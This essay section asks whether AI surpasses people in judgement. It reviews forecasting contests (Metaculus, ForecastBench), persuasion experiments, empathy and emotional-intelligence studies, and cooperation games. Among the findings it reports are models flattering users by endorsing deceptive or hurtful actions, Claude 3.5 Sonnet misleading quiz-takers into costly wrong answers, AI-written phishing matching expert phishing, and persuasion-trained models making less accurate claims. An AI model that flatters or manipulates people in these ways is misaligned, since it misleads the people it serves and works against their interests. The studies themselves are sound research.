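
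Another objection is that a machine could know what is right and not care, just as con artists can be very good at understanding what their victims feel and still cheat them. Bostrom accepted the objection. He wrote that the designers would have to choose a superintelligence's original motivations, and he thought the choice extremely important because greater ability would not correct a bad one.

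Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that machines that reason wisely may be more cooperative and more concerned for the common good, as people who reason wisely tend to be. But they also think shame and guilt help people keep their commitments. A machine might reason as wisely as anyone without feeling either, so the pattern among humans is weak evidence about AI.

Models can already give moral advice that people like. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas with those of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The ratings measure how wise the advice sounded to them, not whether following it would have left anyone better off. Johnson and colleagues ask how humans would know if an AI were wiser than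 them, but have no answer.

### Forecasting as a test of judgement

Forecasting is one part of judgement that researchers can score, because the outcome eventually becomes known. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor made their scepticism testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that much of what happens depends on chance, and that people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

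Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of AI systems with a team of professional forecasters since 2024. The score for each yes-or-no question is

score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and p is the probability that the professionals gave. Suppose the bots say 70% and the professionals say 80%. If the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, they score +41, because the professionals were more confident and wrong. Forecasters therefore do badly if they claim to know more than they do, which makes the contest a rough test of intellectual humility.

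In *FutureEval Spring Results*, the two teams answered the same 99 questions between January and April 2026, on subjects such as petrol prices and whether the US government would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The ten professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts or comments. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. It chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot couldn't make the team through luck on these 99.

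The bots almost caught up in 2026, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. The last column converts each average score into a difference in probability:

| Round | Bots' average score | Probability bots gave to what happened, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
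| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

In the summer, the bots and the team of professionals tied (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring, though individual rankings depend more on luck. Bostrom's standard is the best human brains, so a machine that ties with a good team and loses to some of its members is not a superintelligence at this task.

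Adding more bots made the team worse. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 because the weaker ones pulled the median away from the better forecasts. In the spring, a team of two had done better than the best bot alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can read the news continuously.

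Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. A year earlier, Metaculus's own bots were far from winning. One came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, so the contest against professionals is the stricter test.

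### How close forecasters are to the limit

A tie could mean that the bots are as good as the professionals and no better, or that both are near the limit of what anyone can predict. The score makes it hard to tell. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70%, and a slightly worse one says 65%. Over many such questions the perfect forecaster would lead by only

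100 × (0.7 × ln(0.70/0.65) + 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.35)) ≈ 0.56

points per question. In the spring, the margin of error was more than three points either way. A contest of this size could therefore fail to notice a perfect forecaster if the professionals were already that close to the truth.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, no mind could be "much smarter" than people at this kind of forecasting, and Bostrom's definition would need an exception for it. But nobody has shown that people are at the limit. The superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project were much more accurate than the other participants. They also put in more effort, such as updating their forecasts far more often, so some of the others' errors were probably avoidable. Nobody knows whether the superforecasters could have done better still.

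The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

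Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this was a snapshot of superforecasters working mostly alone, and that they do better in teams and with regular updates. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but these criticisms are fair. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. *The Copier Line* gives some support for this suspicion. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. However, Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus's professionals always win "by a large margin" is out of date.

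Forecasting bots seem to get much of their accuracy from the amount of work they do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans for another. He still thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, because models lack the sense of how things usually go that people get from living. But he now suspects that forecasters often use judgement only because a proper analysis would take too long. If he is right, speed can replace part of the wisdom that seemed to require experience.

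Bots can also get around slow feedback. Hindustan Times describes how developers wipe a bot's memory, give it only the news up to some past date, and ask it to forecast what happened next. They can repeat this as often as they like with different instructions. People can't practise on a past election this way because they remember how it turned out. The method works only if the underlying model's training data didn't reveal the outcome.

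Practising on history is less useful for decisions, because history contains only the policies that someone adopted. Bostrom claimed that a superintelligence would be better at seeing which policies lead to which results. That means answering conditional questions, such as how cutting a city's police budget would change its crime rate. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI still trails the top superforecasters on conditional questions but will improve gradually.

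Long-range AI forecasts are also largely untested. The Cup covers four months, and competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have scored their predictions over several years.

On a strict reading, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since a team of trained people still ties with the best bots. But the professionals' lead fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, so a few more rounds could prove the prediction wrong. AI also has a large advantage in speed and price, which accuracy scores leave out. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. That is about a thousand times faster, the speed-up Bostrom imagined for an upload.

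### Conversation at a human pace

Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence partly because they can't hold a real-time conversation. But a conversation can go only as fast as its slower speaker. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns. To a mind a thousand times faster, that pause would last more than three minutes. While the other person talked for 20 seconds, it would have five and a half hours to think about its reply.

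With that much more time to prepare than a human negotiator, a machine could check facts, recall everything the other person had said, and try out dozens of replies. But it would still hear only about 50 words in those 20 seconds, and each extra hour spent thinking about them would probably add less than the last.

Relationships also take time to form. In 2018 the communication researcher Jeffrey Hall estimated that people need roughly 50 hours together to become casual friends and more than 200 to become close friends. A faster mind might choose better things to do in those hours, but the human would still have to live through them.

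Having many copies gives a different advantage, because they can hold many conversations at once. If 100,000 copies each talked to someone for nine minutes at the same time, they would gather 15,000 hours of conversation, which is more than seven years of full-time work. Their developers could then compare the results to see which approaches had worked. No salesperson or diplomat has ever learned so fast from so many people. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for persuasion.

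### Persuasion

In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which 900 people debated a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without them, its lead wasn't statistically significant. The human opponents were ordinary participants with no training in debate.

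Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study the same year, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) stresses that these methods mattered far more than model size, so persuasive AI needn't be expensive.

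Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model can write relevant facts much faster than a person can type, so much of its advantage may come from the amount of information it provides rather than from special insight into people.

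*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which neither earlier study did. People rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a live text conversation with a human or an AI. To find strong human opponents, the researchers held a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks, with prizes of up to £1,000. The best amateurs also earned about £8 per conversation, depending on how well they did compared with the AI. The AI still out-persuaded its human opponents, including experts.

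This is good evidence that AI is better than skilled people at changing opinions in writing. Speech may be different, because a speaker can't fit in as many facts as a writer. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that talking aloud with an AI changed people's minds more than control conversations did. However, the spoken test included only 24 people, who could also read a transcript as they talked, and it had no human persuader for comparison.

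Narayanan and Kapoor made the narrower prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own self-interest. That condition matters because people give up nothing by telling a researcher that their opinion has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an earlier evaluation in which the largest sacrifice was donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

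*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says that events have already falsified, or soon will, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The evidence on persuading people to act against their own interests is more mixed. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to 101 people. When an AI researched and wrote the emails by itself, 54% of recipients clicked on a link, the same share as for emails from human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. Here AI only matched trained people, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

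In a 2025 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid about 1,200 people to take part in a quiz where correct answers earned money. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk each quiz-taker into a right or a wrong answer. The model was more persuasive in both cases, and the people it misled earned less, so they unknowingly acted against their own interests. The human persuaders had a cash incentive but no special training, so the result does not quite refute the prediction. A better test would repeat the experiment with the much stronger models now available and professional salespeople.

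People may also be able to learn to resist AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the role of a language model in training to learn how training shapes a model's output. AI persuaders then had less success with them across three tasks: donating money, making a payment and choosing a hotel. The effect was in the same direction in each task, but the groups were too small to confirm it for any single one.

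### Understanding, trust and cooperation

Someone can be very persuasive without being a good friend, colleague or mediator. Those roles also depend on understanding people, and models do well on written tests of this. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which describe a situation and ask what someone feels or what would help. The models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. But the tests describe strangers in a few sentences and have an answer key, while a good friend uses years of shared history and can see the other person's face.

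Models can also write replies that people find caring. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from an online forum and compared the doctors' answers with ChatGPT's. Health professionals judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote about 50 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote about 200. The doctors' answers may have seemed less empathetic partly because they didn't have time to write more.

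People's reactions also depend on who they think is speaking. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies written by an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human than when they were labelled as AI. Many would rather wait for a human reply than get an AI reply immediately. If people value sympathy partly because it takes someone's time and attention, a mind that can sympathise instantly with a million people will have trouble providing it, even with well-chosen words.

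Trust can still develop over a few weeks. Also in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot, Therabot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, a much larger drop than in the control group. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial didn't show whether a human therapist would have done better.

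People sometimes trust bad advice. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or hurting someone. When people then discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model, those given a flattering one became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, but they trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Johnson and colleagues' first example of wisdom is a mother, Willa, who persuades her quarrelling children to compromise for the sake of their relationship, whereas a flattering model would have told each child that the other was to blame.

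Cooperation requires commitment as well as understanding. In a 2025 study, Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal. In another game, the players preferred different outcomes and the fair solution was to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, but took turns when the researchers told it to predict the other player's move first. This second failure was easy to correct, and newer models may not need the hint.

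Johnson and colleagues think commitment could be a more lasting problem. People keep promises partly because they would feel guilty or lose their reputation if they broke them, and others know this. An AI copy that exists for one negotiation has no reputation of its own to lose, although its developer does. Even with hours to prepare each sentence, it might be unable to make a promise that the other side had reason to believe.
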